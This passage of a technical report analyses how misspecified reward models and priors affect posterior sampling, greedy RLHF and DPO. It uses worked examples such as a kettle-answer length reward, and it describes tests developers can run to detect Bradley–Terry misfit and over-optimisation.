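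The two faults affect the excess loss differently. If only the prior is wrong, the excess loss is at most the KL divergence from the true prior to the assumed one, however long the learner runs. For example, if each of two options is equally likely to be good or bad and the learner assumes 60/40, the excess loss is at most 0.14 per round.

When every candidate reward is wrong, the excess loss grows with every outcome, and the bound soon becomes useless. In our example, a learner that is certain the win rates are 0.60 and 0.65 is within 5 percentage points of the truth on both. It always picks the better arm, so its regret is zero. But its excess loss grows by 0.0054 per outcome, so after about 190 rounds the penalty exceeds 1, the largest possible regret.

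*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to problems with contexts, but the penalty is twice as large for the same total excess loss. In the paper's experiments, models that predicted past data better led to lower regret.

The penalty doesn't shrink as T grows, and Cai and colleagues construct an example showing that this isn't just a weakness of the proof. Each option is labeled "safe" or "risky". Safe options succeed half the time, and the learner is given this rate. Risky options are equally likely to have a success rate of 75% or 25%, but the learner assigns the 75% rate a probability of only 1/T². If it has one option of each kind, the probability that it ever tries the risky one is at most 1/T, or one in a million over a million rounds. When the risky option's success rate is 75%, the learner almost certainly loses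 0.25 in expected reward every round.

The excess loss in this construction isn't small, though, and can be as high as 6.6 for a million rounds. It grows like log T because the prior probability of a good risky option shrinks as the horizon grows. With a fixed prior, the learner would eventually try the risky option and the loss per round would fall toward zero, as Liu and Li's bound implies. The construction therefore shows that a learner can lose at a constant rate over any given horizon, but it leaves open whether the penalty has the right size when the excess loss is small.

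Approximating the posterior is another source of error. *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) gives examples in which the approximation stays within a small constant KL divergence of the exact posterior, yet the regret of posterior sampling grows linearly in T. These examples bound the divergence in only one direction, and the paper's guarantee, which is for a different algorithm, requires bounds in both directions.

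### Tempered posteriors

A *tempered posterior* raises the likelihood to a power η below 1 before applying Bayes' rule, so the learner draws weaker conclusions from the same data. Tempering is a common precaution when people don't trust their model. In the two-model case, it multiplies every change in the log-odds by η.

Tempering doesn't change the signs of Δ₁ and Δ₂, so the regime stays the same. In the self-defeating regime, η cancels from the equation for f, so the learner still loses 0.066 per round. Tempering also doesn't repair a poor prior, because the true model starts with the same small probability and now needs 1/η times as much evidence to recover.

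Tempering reduces the role of luck in the self-confirming regime. With η = 0.1, we estimate that the chance of settling on arm 1 falls from 35% to 23%. This improvement depends on the prior, because the average evidence favours Model 2 only while the learner's belief in Model 1 is below 58%. If the prior gives Model 1 a probability of 70%, tempering makes the wrong outcome more likely.

### Wider priors and wider classes

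Spreading the prior more evenly over the same models repairs a poor prior, but Liu and Li's bounds imply a tradeoff. Zhang and colleagues note that the standard guarantees for posterior sampling, which have no lasting penalty, assume spread-out priors that make the learner try every option. In simulations with ten options, Cai and colleagues found that a uniform prior, which ignores prior information, led to more regret than a predictor trained on earlier problems. That predictor did nearly as well as a learner that knew the true prior.

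Adding models can repair a wrong class, but widening the prior over the existing models can't. Suppose we add a third model with the true win rates, 0.55 and 0.70, to the self-confirming example, and the learner gives it a probability of 1% and Model 1 the other 99%. The new model predicts arm 1 slightly better than Model 1 does, so the two become equally probable after about 900 plays of arm 1, or sooner if the learner also tries arm 2. With the true model included, the learner's problem is only a poor prior, which data can correct. But the more models we add, the less prior probability is left for each.

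When there are few options, the learner can give each one its own win rate, with its own prior, so that it doesn't exclude any combination of win rates. *Self-Sparring*, which Novoseller and colleagues' algorithm builds on, works this way and has an asymptotic no-regret guarantee. But the learner can't use what it learns about one option to predict another.

### Forced exploration

The learner can also choose at random in some fraction of rounds. This helps when the prior is poor because the learner still tries options it doesn't believe are best. Liu and Li compare posterior sampling with EXP4, the forerunner of the Exp4.P algorithm used in sparring. EXP4 can treat each model as an adviser and explores at a rate γ. Its regret is of order KTγ + ln(1/p)/γ. With two actions (K = 2), a million rounds (T = 1,000,000), γ = 0.001 and p = 0.01%, this is about 11,200, compared with 100,000 for posterior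 sampling.

With a wrong class, random choices help much less if the learner still updates the same posterior. In the self-confirming example, a learner that is nearly certain of Model 1 pulls arm 2 only in random rounds, and in only half of those. The evidence from arm 2 outweighs the evidence from arm 1 only if at least 84% of all rounds are random. In the self-defeating example, the loss stays at 0.066 per round until more than 88% of rounds are random. The evidence from the two arms still has to cancel, so the learner's choices in the other rounds offset the random ones.

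Yet a little exploration produces more than enough data to find the better arm. If 1% of a million rounds are random, the learner tries each arm at least 5,000 times. Counting wins in those rounds would estimate the 0.15 difference with a standard error of about 0.01. A learner that otherwise plays arm 2 would lose about 750 expected wins to the random rounds, whereas one that settles on arm 1 would lose 150,000.

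The posterior can't use this because it weights models by how well they predict, and both models predict badly. EXP4, like the policy learners described earlier, weights them by the results of following their advice. Model 2 recommends the better arm in all three examples in the table, so EXP4 would learn to follow it.

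## Learners held close to a reference policy

A learner that pays a penalty for leaving a reference policy makes random choices even without forced exploration, because its best policy is itself random. The objective is the one from RLHF:

J(π) = average reward − (1/η) · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here η is 1/β in the notation of the DPO section, so a small η keeps the policy close to the reference. The best policy for a reward R is again proportional to π_ref · exp(ηR).

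Several papers from 2025 and 2026 prove that this randomness can replace deliberate exploration. They all assume that the reward class contains the true reward, but one inequality in the proofs holds without that assumption and limits how much a wrong reward can hurt performance.

### Greedy sampling

The algorithm in Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, repeats four steps:

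1. draw one response from the current policy and another from the reference policy
2. ask a person which is better
3. fit a Bradley–Terry reward to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood
4. adopt the best policy for that reward

It is *greedy* because step 4 uses the fitted reward with no bonus for uncertain responses. In an ordinary bandit this can fail, since an option that loses its first few comparisons may never be tried again. Here the policy keeps sampling every response because, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, it multiplies each response's reference probability by between e^(−η) and e^η. With η = 1, a response that the reference policy gives 10% of the time never falls below about 3.7%.

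Wu and colleagues prove that regret against the best policy for J grows like log T, whereas the usual rate is √T. Their bound also contains the *eluder dimension*, which measures how often a new choice can surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove it. For a class of N rewards and a failure probability δ, their bound is of order

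η · e^(2η) · log T · log(NT/δ)

The constants are large. With η = 1, 22,000 rewards and δ = 5%, we calculate a bound of about 1.07 million for a million rounds, which is more than the learner could lose. After a billion rounds, the bound falls to 0.002 per round.

The factor e^(2η) also grows quickly as the penalty weakens. Wang and colleagues compare greedy sampling with a learner that adds a bonus for uncertainty. The second learner's bound has no exponential factor but depends on the eluder dimension. In their simulation with three actions and observed rewards, greedy sampling had much lower regret for small and moderate η, and the learner with the bonus had lower regret when η was large.

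### Where the proofs need the truth

For Bradley–Terry feedback, Wang and colleagues first bound each round's shortfall by η times a mean squared error in reward differences. They then bound the fit's total squared error on past comparisons. Finally, they use the limits on probability ratios to transfer this bound from the policies that produced the data to the policy in the first step, which introduces a factor of e^(2η).

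Only the bound on the fitted reward's error needs realizability. The bound requires the fitted reward to fit the data at least as well as the true reward does, which is guaranteed only if the true reward was among the candidates. Wu and colleagues use realizability at the same step.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds an exploration bonus that is larger for pairs unlike those in past comparisons. The proof that this bonus covers the learner's uncertainty still assumes that the true reward is linear in known features.

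### What a wrong reward costs

Let π* again be the best policy for the true reward, and π̂ the best policy for the fitted one. As with DPO, the shortfall of any policy π is a KL divergence:

J(π*) − J(π) = (1/η) · KL(π‖π*)

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive this identity in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* and point out that the formula for π* doesn't require realizability. The identity follows from substituting DPO's expression for the reward into J.

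Wang and colleagues then imagine moving the reward gradually from the true function to the fitted one and track how J changes. Their Lemma 7 gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ η · (mean squared error in reward differences)

Each difference is between a response from an intermediate policy and one from the reference policy. The intermediate policy is the best policy for some mixture of the two rewards. The proof uses calculus and holds for any fitted reward, so the lemma does not require realizability. It does require π̂ to be exactly the best policy for the fitted reward. The one-parameter DPO examples violate this condition because their policy class is too small.

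With rewards between 0 and 1, the intermediate policy gives no response more than e^η times its reference probability. Therefore

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ η · e^η · (mean squared error on pairs from the reference policy)

Suppose this squared error is 0.01, so a typical reward difference is off by 0.1. With η = 1 the shortfall is at most 0.027. With η = 10 the bound is about 2,200, which is useless because the shortfall can never exceed 2. (Keeping track of variances instead of squared errors divides the bound by four, which doesn't help at η = 10.)

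This bound has two advantages over the ε√K·T bound for MinMaxDB. First, the loss is quadratic in the error, so halving the error divides the bound by four. A small error in the reward moves the policy only slightly, and because J has a smooth maximum, a slight move away from it lowers J very little. Without the penalty, the same error could change which response ranks first, and the learner would lose the whole gap between the top two.

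The other advantage is that a developer can collect the data over which the error is averaged, because they already have the reference policy. The exponential factor arises because the bound uses an average. If no reward difference anywhere is off by more than 0.1, another bound from Wang and colleagues limits the shortfall to η/8 times 0.01, or 0.0125 at η = 10. But an average of 0.01 also allows large errors on responses that the reference policy rarely gives, and a weak penalty lets the policy move towards those responses.

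The kettle example shows this happening. Rescale the true rewards to ½ for Short, 1 for Medium and 0 for Long. Suppose the reference policy gives Short and Medium 49.9% of the time each, and Long 0.2%. The reward class still contains only multiples of length. Almost all the informative comparisons are between Short and Medium, and Medium wins 62% of them, so the fit concludes that longer is better. It gives Short a reward of 0, Medium 0.48 and Long 0.96. Its mean squared error on reference pairs is only 0.009:

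| Policy | Short | Medium | Long | Mean true reward | Shortfall in J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.2% | 0.75 | – |
| Best for the true reward, η = 1 | 37.7% | 62.2% | 0.1% | 0.81 | 0 |
| Best for the fitted reward, η = 1 | 38.0% | 61.6% | 0.4% | 0.81 | 0.003 |
| Best for the true reward, η = 10 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0.0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Best for the fitted reward, η = 10 | 0.5% | 66.4% | 33.1% | 0.67 | 0.45 |

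At η = 1, using the wrong reward barely hurts performance. At η = 10, the policy gives the worst answer a third of the time and does worse than the reference policy. This loss is serious, though far below the bound of about 1,900.

### Whether the fit controls this error

The bound concerns errors in rewards, while maximum likelihood minimises the KL divergence between true and modelled win probabilities. This distinction hardly matters if the Bradley–Terry model holds and rewards lie between 0 and 1. When the reward difference for a pair is off by D, the KL divergence for that pair is between D²/(2e²) and D²/8. The lower limit follows from Pinsker's inequality and the smallest slope of the logistic function over this range, and the upper limit follows from its largest slope, ¼.

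Let ε² be the smallest mean squared error that any reward in the class achieves on reference pairs. With unlimited data from those pairs, the fit's squared error is then at most e²/4, or about 1.85, times ε², and so

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 1.85 · η · e^η · ε²

We combined these steps ourselves, and the result is not a published theorem. Without realizability, more data can't remove the loss, but the result still guarantees that the loss is small if both η and ε are small.

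Our bound weakens when the comparisons come from a source other than the reference policy. In their theorems for fixed datasets, Wu and colleagues use a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of a pair's probability under the reference policy to its probability in the data. If some response is ten times rarer in the data than under the reference policy, the coefficient is at least 10, and our bound grows by the same factor. The coefficient is 1 when both responses are drawn from the reference policy.

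This argument assumes the logistic link, but Wang and colleagues have a separate lemma that assumes neither a link nor a reward. It applies to learners that fit win probabilities directly and aim for a regularised von Neumann winner. The shortfall is at most 2η·e^η times the mean squared error in the win probabilities, averaged over pairs with one response from the learner and one from the reference policy. The lemma also doesn't require realizability, and it allows cyclic preferences.

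### When the policy collects its own data

Hong and colleagues have published a misspecified version for a learner that observes rewards. Their learner knows that some function in the class is within ζ of the true reward everywhere, and adds ζ to its bonus for uncertainty. They state a regret bound of order

η · ( d · log(NT/δ) + Tζ² )

where d is the eluder dimension. With η = 1 and ζ = 0.05, the second term is 2,500 over a million rounds, ignoring constants.

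The misspecification term is probably too small. The proof replaces a sum of squared uncertainties with d, but the definitions seem to give d times a quantity that grows with Tζ². Correcting this would multiply the term by d. The bandit problem with one good arm among many also suggests that such a factor is necessary. If the reference policy is uniform and η is just large enough for the best policy to favour the good arm, a learner that hasn't found the arm loses a fixed share of its reward every round. When the numbers of features and arms grow at suitable rates, ηζ² shrinks to zero relative to that loss.

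Hong and colleagues leave preference feedback to future work, and there seems to be no theorem for greedy sampling under misspecification. The proof by Wang and colleagues suggests the form such a theorem would take. If some reward in the class is within ζ of the true reward everywhere, the fit's squared error on past comparisons should settle below about 7.4ζ², and the long-run loss per round below about 7.4 · η · e^(2η) · ζ². With η = 1 and ζ = 0.05, the bound on the loss is about 0.14.

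The exponent is 2η instead of η because the learner's past policies may have avoided the responses that matter now. In the worst case, data from the learner's own policies are therefore less reliable than data from the reference policy, but in the kettle example they are much better. At η = 10, we calculate that greedy sampling settles on a policy that gives Long 5.9% of the time instead of 33.1%, and the shortfall drops from 0.45 to 0.08. As the policy moves towards Long, the algorithm collects more comparisons that Long loses, and these reduce the fitted reward for length.

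*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* describes a related benefit in online DPO when the class is correct. Each batch of comparisons improves the policy, and the improved policy produces a more informative next batch, even without an exploration bonus.

### How good the benchmark is

All these guarantees compare the learner with the best policy for J, which may be far worse than always giving the best response. Suppose one response has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and the reference policy gives the good response 0.1% of the time. With η = 1, the best policy for J gives it 0.27% of the time, so a learner that matches this policy exactly has a mean reward of only 0.0027.

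A larger η improves the benchmark but weakens the guarantee. For the best policy to give the good response half the time, e^η must be about 1,000, so η is about 6.9. The factor η·e^η is then about 6,900, and keeping the bound below 0.1 requires a root-mean-square error below 0.004 in reward differences. In general, favouring a response with reference probability p requires e^η to be about 1/p, so rarer good responses require a more accurate reward. This also explains why Zhang and colleagues can call exploration that relies on the policy's own randomness provably suboptimal when good responses rarely appear by chance. The results on greedy sampling keep η fixed and don't require the learner to find such responses reliably.

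Some applications drop the penalty at the end and use the fitted reward to pick a single response. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) measures how much reward the top-ranked response loses compared with the truly best one. The expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons when the data come from the reference policy, and the total loss under greedy online learning stays bounded however many rounds there are. Both results assume that the class contains the true reward and that, under every reward in the class, the best response beats all others by at least a fixed margin.

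Without realizability, picking the top response also removes the protection that the penalty provides. In the kettle example, the fitted reward ranks Long first whether the comparisons come from the reference policy or from greedy sampling. Sampling from the regularised policy at η = 1 loses 0.003 in J. Picking the top response under the same fitted reward always gives Long and loses 1, the largest possible loss. More data of the same kind won't change that.

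## Reward models for language models, which are never exactly right

In the kettle example we know the true rewards, so we can calculate how wrong a fitted reward is. A developer who trains a language model doesn't know the true rewards. They have a neural network fitted to comparisons, a loss that may look low, and a policy trained to get high scores from the network.

### How badly Bradley–Terry fits

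The Chatbot Arena leaderboard has enough votes on the same pairs to test the Bradley–Terry model closely. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models. They suspected that Bradley–Terry fails for close relatives, such as two versions of one model. They therefore set the log-odds of a win to k times the difference in scores, with k = 1 for unrelated models, and estimated k for relatives. Under Bradley–Terry, every k would be 1:

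| Pair | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 |

With a k of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. This is probably because very similar models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so users judge them on the few details that differ. These estimates leave out ties, and counting them lowers k from 1.37 to 1.21. A much smaller set of votes from 2025 suggests the same effect.

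The misfit is mainly in the size of the differences, and correcting for it hardly changes the order of the leaderboard. Bakshi and colleagues found that models that allow cyclic preferences predict new votes almost no better than models that don't.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* also reports departures from Bradley–Terry in Arena votes that are too large to be sampling noise. It attributes them to people paying less attention when a difference is hard to see. That would make votes between near-copies less decisive, but Bakshi and colleagues found them more decisive. Differences between users could also produce the departures, and the Arena data can't be used to distinguish the two explanations.

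None of this transfers directly to reward models, because Arena gives a language model one score across all prompts, whereas a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. Preference datasets do, however, mix pairs of near-identical answers sampled from a single policy with pairs of answers from different models. Bakshi and colleagues hypothesize that the same distortion may occur there.

Developers also use language models as annotators, and the evidence of misfit is stronger for their preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four tasks, such as choosing the funnier joke or choosing which person a runaway car should hit. They tested a condition that holds for any reward function with an increasing link. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then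 A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

The models' choices fell short of this by more than noise would explain. On the car dilemmas, the median excess shortfall ranged from 2.6 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B. Chawla and colleagues held the prompt wording and the order of the options fixed, so neither can fully explain the shortfall. Their claim that no link function could fit is slightly too strong, because the test uses Borda counts in place of the unknown rewards. Some of the inconsistency is also error, since it appears even when models compare the populations of US cities.

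In most cases, a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single one. When fitted to human votes on the car dilemmas, the mixture gave 59% of its weight to a model that favored protecting children and pregnant women and 26% to one that favored protecting high-status, law-abiding people, whereas a single reward function has to average the two.

Better judges are not always more consistent. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports fewer intransitive triplets for GPT-4o than for the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. But when judges reasoned step by step before comparing pairs, accuracy and intransitivity both rose.

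### What a low loss guarantees

Suppose there is enough data that the training loss and expected loss match. The logistic loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, on every comparison that the reward model ranks wrongly. The *ranking error*, the share of comparisons in which the loser gets the higher reward, is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.69. If the average loss is 0.1, the ranking error is at most about 14%.

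But people's choices are noisy, which keeps the loss high. If annotators prefer Medium to Short 75% of the time, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.56, and the bound is 81%, which is too high to be useful. Theorists therefore look at *excess* loss, the amount by which a model's loss exceeds the lowest in its class, and ask whether a small excess loss implies a small excess ranking error.

Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that, for some classes of reward functions, a small excess loss does not guarantee a small excess ranking error. Their Theorem 4.3 covers classes that contain the zero function and can rank any given pair either way. In these classes, for every ε > 0, there is also a pair whose rewards differ by less than ε under every function in the class. Any bound that holds for all data distributions must then allow an excess ranking error of 100%, even when the excess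 loss is zero.

The proof needs only one pair:

1. Pick a pair that no function in the class separates by ε, and let all the data be comparisons of this pair, with the second response always winning.
2. Some function ranks the second response first, so the lowest possible ranking error is 0.
3. The zero function gives both responses the same reward. Mohri and Zhong count a tie as a preference for the first response, so its ranking error is 1.
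4. The loss of the zero function is Φ(0), where Φ is the loss as a function of the winner's lead. No function in the class can get below Φ(ε). As ε shrinks, the excess loss vanishes but the ranking error stays at 1.

With the logistic loss and ε = 0.01, the zero function's excess loss is only 0.005. The proof doesn't depend on the rule about ties. Since the class can rank the pair either way, it also contains a function that strictly prefers the wrong response, with excess loss at most 0.01.

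### How much the theorem matters

The construction requires severe misspecification. People always prefer the second response, but no function in the class gives that preference a probability above 50.25%. If the class contained the true preferences, people would choose between the two responses almost at random, and ranking the pair wrongly would add at most half a percentage point to the ranking error.

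A standard argument makes this general. Let p be the true probability that one response wins and q the modelled one. If the model ranks the pair wrongly, p and q lie on opposite sides of ½, so the added ranking error is

|2p − 1| ≤ 2|p − q| ≤ √(2 KL(p‖q))

The second step uses Pinsker's inequality to show that the excess ranking error, averaged over pairs, is at most √(2δ), where δ is the average KL divergence from the true preferences to the modelled ones. This bound holds for every class of reward models. When the class contains the truth, δ is the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.005 adds at most 10 percentage points of ranking error. Otherwise, δ also includes the divergence from the true preferences to those of the best model in the class. In the one-pair example, δ is 0.69 and the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee.

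The theorem's assumptions also exclude some networks. If a class of networks can rank a pair correctly and multiply its rewards by any positive number, it can make the gap between that pair's rewards arbitrarily large, which violates the assumption that some pairs always get nearly equal rewards. Mohri and Zhong describe language models as having unbounded outputs, and they prove that such a model can drive both the loss and the ranking error to zero on a finite set of pairs with noiseless, consistent labels. The negative result therefore applies to networks whose rewards have a limited scale, for instance because of regularisation or brief fine-tuning.

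The harm from a wrong ranking depends on why the two rewards are close. If the responses are paraphrases, the error is harmless. But a smooth network may also give similar rewards to "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" because they differ by only one character, and ranking those wrongly could be harmful. Both errors count equally in the theorem.

### Asking for a margin

Mohri and Zhong's remedy is to train with the loss Φ(lead − γ), which keeps pushing until the winner leads by clearly more than a margin γ. A wrongly ranked pair now costs at least Φ(−γ), so

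ranking error ≤ average shifted loss / Φ(−γ)

Their version of the guarantee for excess loss has an additional term, which measures how far the class is from being able to meet the margin. In the one-pair example, we calculate that this term is 0.994 with a margin of 1 and 0.993 with no margin. The guarantee therefore remains useless in the case that motivates it, because adding a margin to the loss doesn't enable the class to separate two responses that it couldn't separate before.

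A stricter version avoids the additional term by requiring every function to separate every pair by at least γ. Mohri and Zhong point out that continuous networks can't generally do this. If a network prefers one response for some prompts and the other response for different prompts, the difference between the two responses' scores passes through zero somewhere in between.

The training method they propose, SA-DPO, sets each pair's margin in proportion to how much the two responses differ in meaning. They trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and compared it with DPO and with SimPO, a variant that uses the same margin for every pair. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs, averaged over five runs:

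| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| More different half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| More similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

The gain is largest on the most ambiguous pairs, where SA-DPO requires the smallest margins. This is a good reason to adapt the margin to the pair, but it only weakly supports the theorem, under which such pairs would need more separation.

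### From a small error to a bad policy

A reward model that is accurate on its training data can still lead to a bad policy, because the policy is optimised to produce responses with high predicted rewards, and the model may overrate responses that were rare in the data. Suppose a reward model for the kettle question correctly scores Short at ½ and Medium at 1, but scores Long at 1.1 instead of 0. If Long makes up 0.2% of the data, the average error is only 0.0022, but the policy that maximises this reward always chooses Long, the worst answer.

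In a paper for the 2025 ICML conference, Lukas Fluri and colleagues call this *error-regret mismatch*. They call a data distribution *safe* if every reward model with an average error below ε leads to a policy with regret below L. They measure error as a fraction of the true reward's range, and regret as a fraction of the largest possible regret.

If the data cover every response, they are safe when the reward model's average error, ε, is small enough, but the required ε can be tiny. For a single prompt, their sufficient condition is that ε is below about p·L/√2, where p is the rarest response's share of the data and L is the regret the developer tolerates. They show that this condition can't be relaxed by more than a factor of √2. If the rarest response makes up one in a million and the developer tolerates a regret of 10%, this condition requires an average error below about 0.00000007.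 A misspecified reward class may never reach that level, however many comparisons people make.

For a fixed ε, no dataset is safe if there are at least 1/ε bad policies that have no responses in common. With ε = 1%, a hundred styles of harmful answer are enough, because at least one of them must make up 1% or less of any dataset. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model could rate that style highly and still have a low average error.

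A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. They prove that data from the reference policy are unsafe for RLHF whenever, for every prompt, some bad response is rare enough. This is consistent with the η·e^η bound in the previous section because that bound assumes fitted rewards between 0 and 1. Take η = 1 and a bad response with a reference probability of one in a million. If its learned reward is 14 points above that of every other response, the trained policy gives it 55% of the time. If learned rewards can differ by at most 1, its probability stays below three in a million. The penalty's protection therefore depends partly on limiting the range of the learned reward.

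With the penalty, a small enough reward model error guarantees that training improves on the reference policy, provided the data cover everything and the reference policy isn't already optimal for the penalised objective. The error may again have to be tiny.

All these results are about the worst reward model that fits the data. Fluri and colleagues expect trained networks to do better, and they leave open how many real failures this mechanism explains.

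### Over-optimisation

The usual symptom is that the true reward rises at first and then falls, while the learned reward keeps rising. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* cites earlier experiments in which reward models degraded under this kind of pressure. The kettle example reproduces the pattern with no training at all. Suppose the length-based reward from the previous section picks the best of n samples from the reference policy used there:

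| Samples n | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward | Share of Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.2% |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 86.5% |

With eight samples, the wrong reward does almost as well as the true one, because the choice is usually between Short and Medium, which it ranks correctly. Beyond about 145 samples, it does worse than picking at random. The learned reward keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that number would see steady progress.

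### Testing triangles

A developer can check for some of these problems before and after training. The most direct test of Bradley–Terry is to collect many votes on all three pairs among three responses to one prompt and see whether the odds multiply. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each 70% of the time:

| How often A beats C | What follows for these three responses |
|---|---|
| 84.5% | Bradley–Terry fits |
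| Another value above 70% | Another increasing link could fit |
| 50% to 70% | No increasing link fits |
| Below 50% | The preferences are cyclic |

The test needs few comparisons to find a large failure but thousands to tell link functions apart. If A's true win rate against C is only 70%, about 40 comparisons put the result two standard errors from 84.5%. A normal link predicts 85.3%, and distinguishing that from 84.5% takes about 8,000 comparisons of A with C if the other two win rates are known exactly. If the developer has to estimate those rates too, it takes about 18,000 comparisons of each pair.

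Most preference datasets have too few votes per pair for this, so the developer has to pool many triangles. Noise alone can then create cycles. With one vote per pair, three evenly matched responses form a cycle a quarter of the time. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models' taste in films, accounts for this by comparing the number of cycles with the number in data simulated from the fitted Bradley–Terry model.

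Passing the test is evidence that a Bradley–Terry reward exists, which is one half of realizability. Showing that maximum likelihood is consistent also requires evidence that the network can represent that reward. If another increasing link fits instead, a Bradley–Terry fit to balanced comparisons still ranks responses correctly, by the Borda argument. If no such link fits, the developer can use guarantees that hold for any preferences, such as those for a von Neumann winner.

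### Measuring the misfit on held-out data

The loss of a Bradley–Terry fit is the entropy of people's choices plus the misfit, and a developer usually doesn't know the entropy. To bound the misfit without knowing it, the developer can train a second model that takes both responses as input and predicts the winner without giving each response a reward. This model's held-out loss can't fall below the entropy, except by sampling error. If its loss is lower than the reward model's, the difference is therefore a lower bound on the reward model's misfit. Ye and colleagues reported higher RewardBench scores for their general preference model, which is a version of this check that uses accuracy instead of loss.

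If the pairwise model does better, the developer has a reason to use a learner for general preferences, because its guarantee then has a smaller misspecification term. If the pairwise model does no better, that is only weak evidence that the reward model is correct, because both models may miss the same patterns in the preferences.

Having two people label each held-out pair gives an actual estimate. Let q be the modelled probability that the first response wins, and let y₁ and y₂ be 1 or 0 according to whether each annotator picked it. If the annotators are independent draws from the same population, the average of

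(y₁ − q)(y₂ − q)

has an expected value equal to the mean squared error (p − q)², because the noise in the two labels cancels. For the length-only model in the original kettle data, the true value is 0.038, which corresponds to a typical error of 19.5 percentage points. With 10,000 pairs labelled twice, the estimate would be within about 0.005 of it.

This number is the ε² in the guarantees that use an average error on the data. It can support the η·e^η bound if the pairs come from the reference policy and a Bradley–Terry reward exists. Other guarantees need a small error on every pair, which an average can't establish.

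### Refitting with different weights

The weighting test from the start of the report requires no new labels. In the kettle example, Short–Medium comparisons make up 90% of the data, and the fitted coefficient on length is 0.78. If the developer reweights the data so that both kinds of comparison count equally, the coefficient becomes −0.30, and the model gives shorter answers higher rewards. With a neural network, the developer should first refit several times with the original weights, since the rewards also change from one training run to the next.

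A large change is a sign of misspecification and a reason against using DPO on unbalanced pairs. If nothing changes, the developer has some support for using the rewards under the other weightings they tried, but this isn't evidence that the model is right, as the four-option example with the wrong link showed.

Reweighting can't help with responses that are missing from the data, but a developer can calculate how well the comparisons cover the responses that matter. Pukdee and colleagues did this with a measure they call connectivity. They trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts and responses, using another reward model's labels. The model trained on SHP, which had high connectivity to the test data, was 78.4% accurate. HH-RLHF had less than a quarter of that connectivity, and its model was 74.0% accurate,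 although it separated responses more widely. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave the highest accuracy, 82.2%, even though its connectivity was between those of SHP and HH-RLHF, so accuracy doesn't depend on coverage alone.

### Comparing the trained policy's own outputs

The last check is to ask people whether they prefer responses sampled from the trained policy or from the reference policy. This requires no reward model, so misspecification can't bias it. In the best-of-n example, it would reveal the decline that the learned reward doesn't show.

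It can also support an agnostic guarantee. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of the policy during training and collects 5,000 fresh comparisons of each with the reference policy. By Hoeffding's inequality, all 20 measured win rates are within 2.6 percentage points of the true win rates with 95% probability. The version with the highest measured win rate then has a true win rate at most 5.2 points below the best of the 20. The guarantee holds whatever people's preferences are, but if those preferences are cyclic, the version that does best against the reference policy may still lose to another version.

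The same comparisons show how accurate the reward model is on the trained policy's outputs. This is only part of what the regularised theory requires, because the bound behind η·e^η averages the error over a range of policies from the best one to the trained one, and the comparisons cover only the trained one. Adding the comparisons to the training data also helps, as it did for greedy sampling in the kettle example.

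Rare failures are harder to find by sampling responses. If the policy gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, a sample of 5,000 has a 39% chance of containing one.
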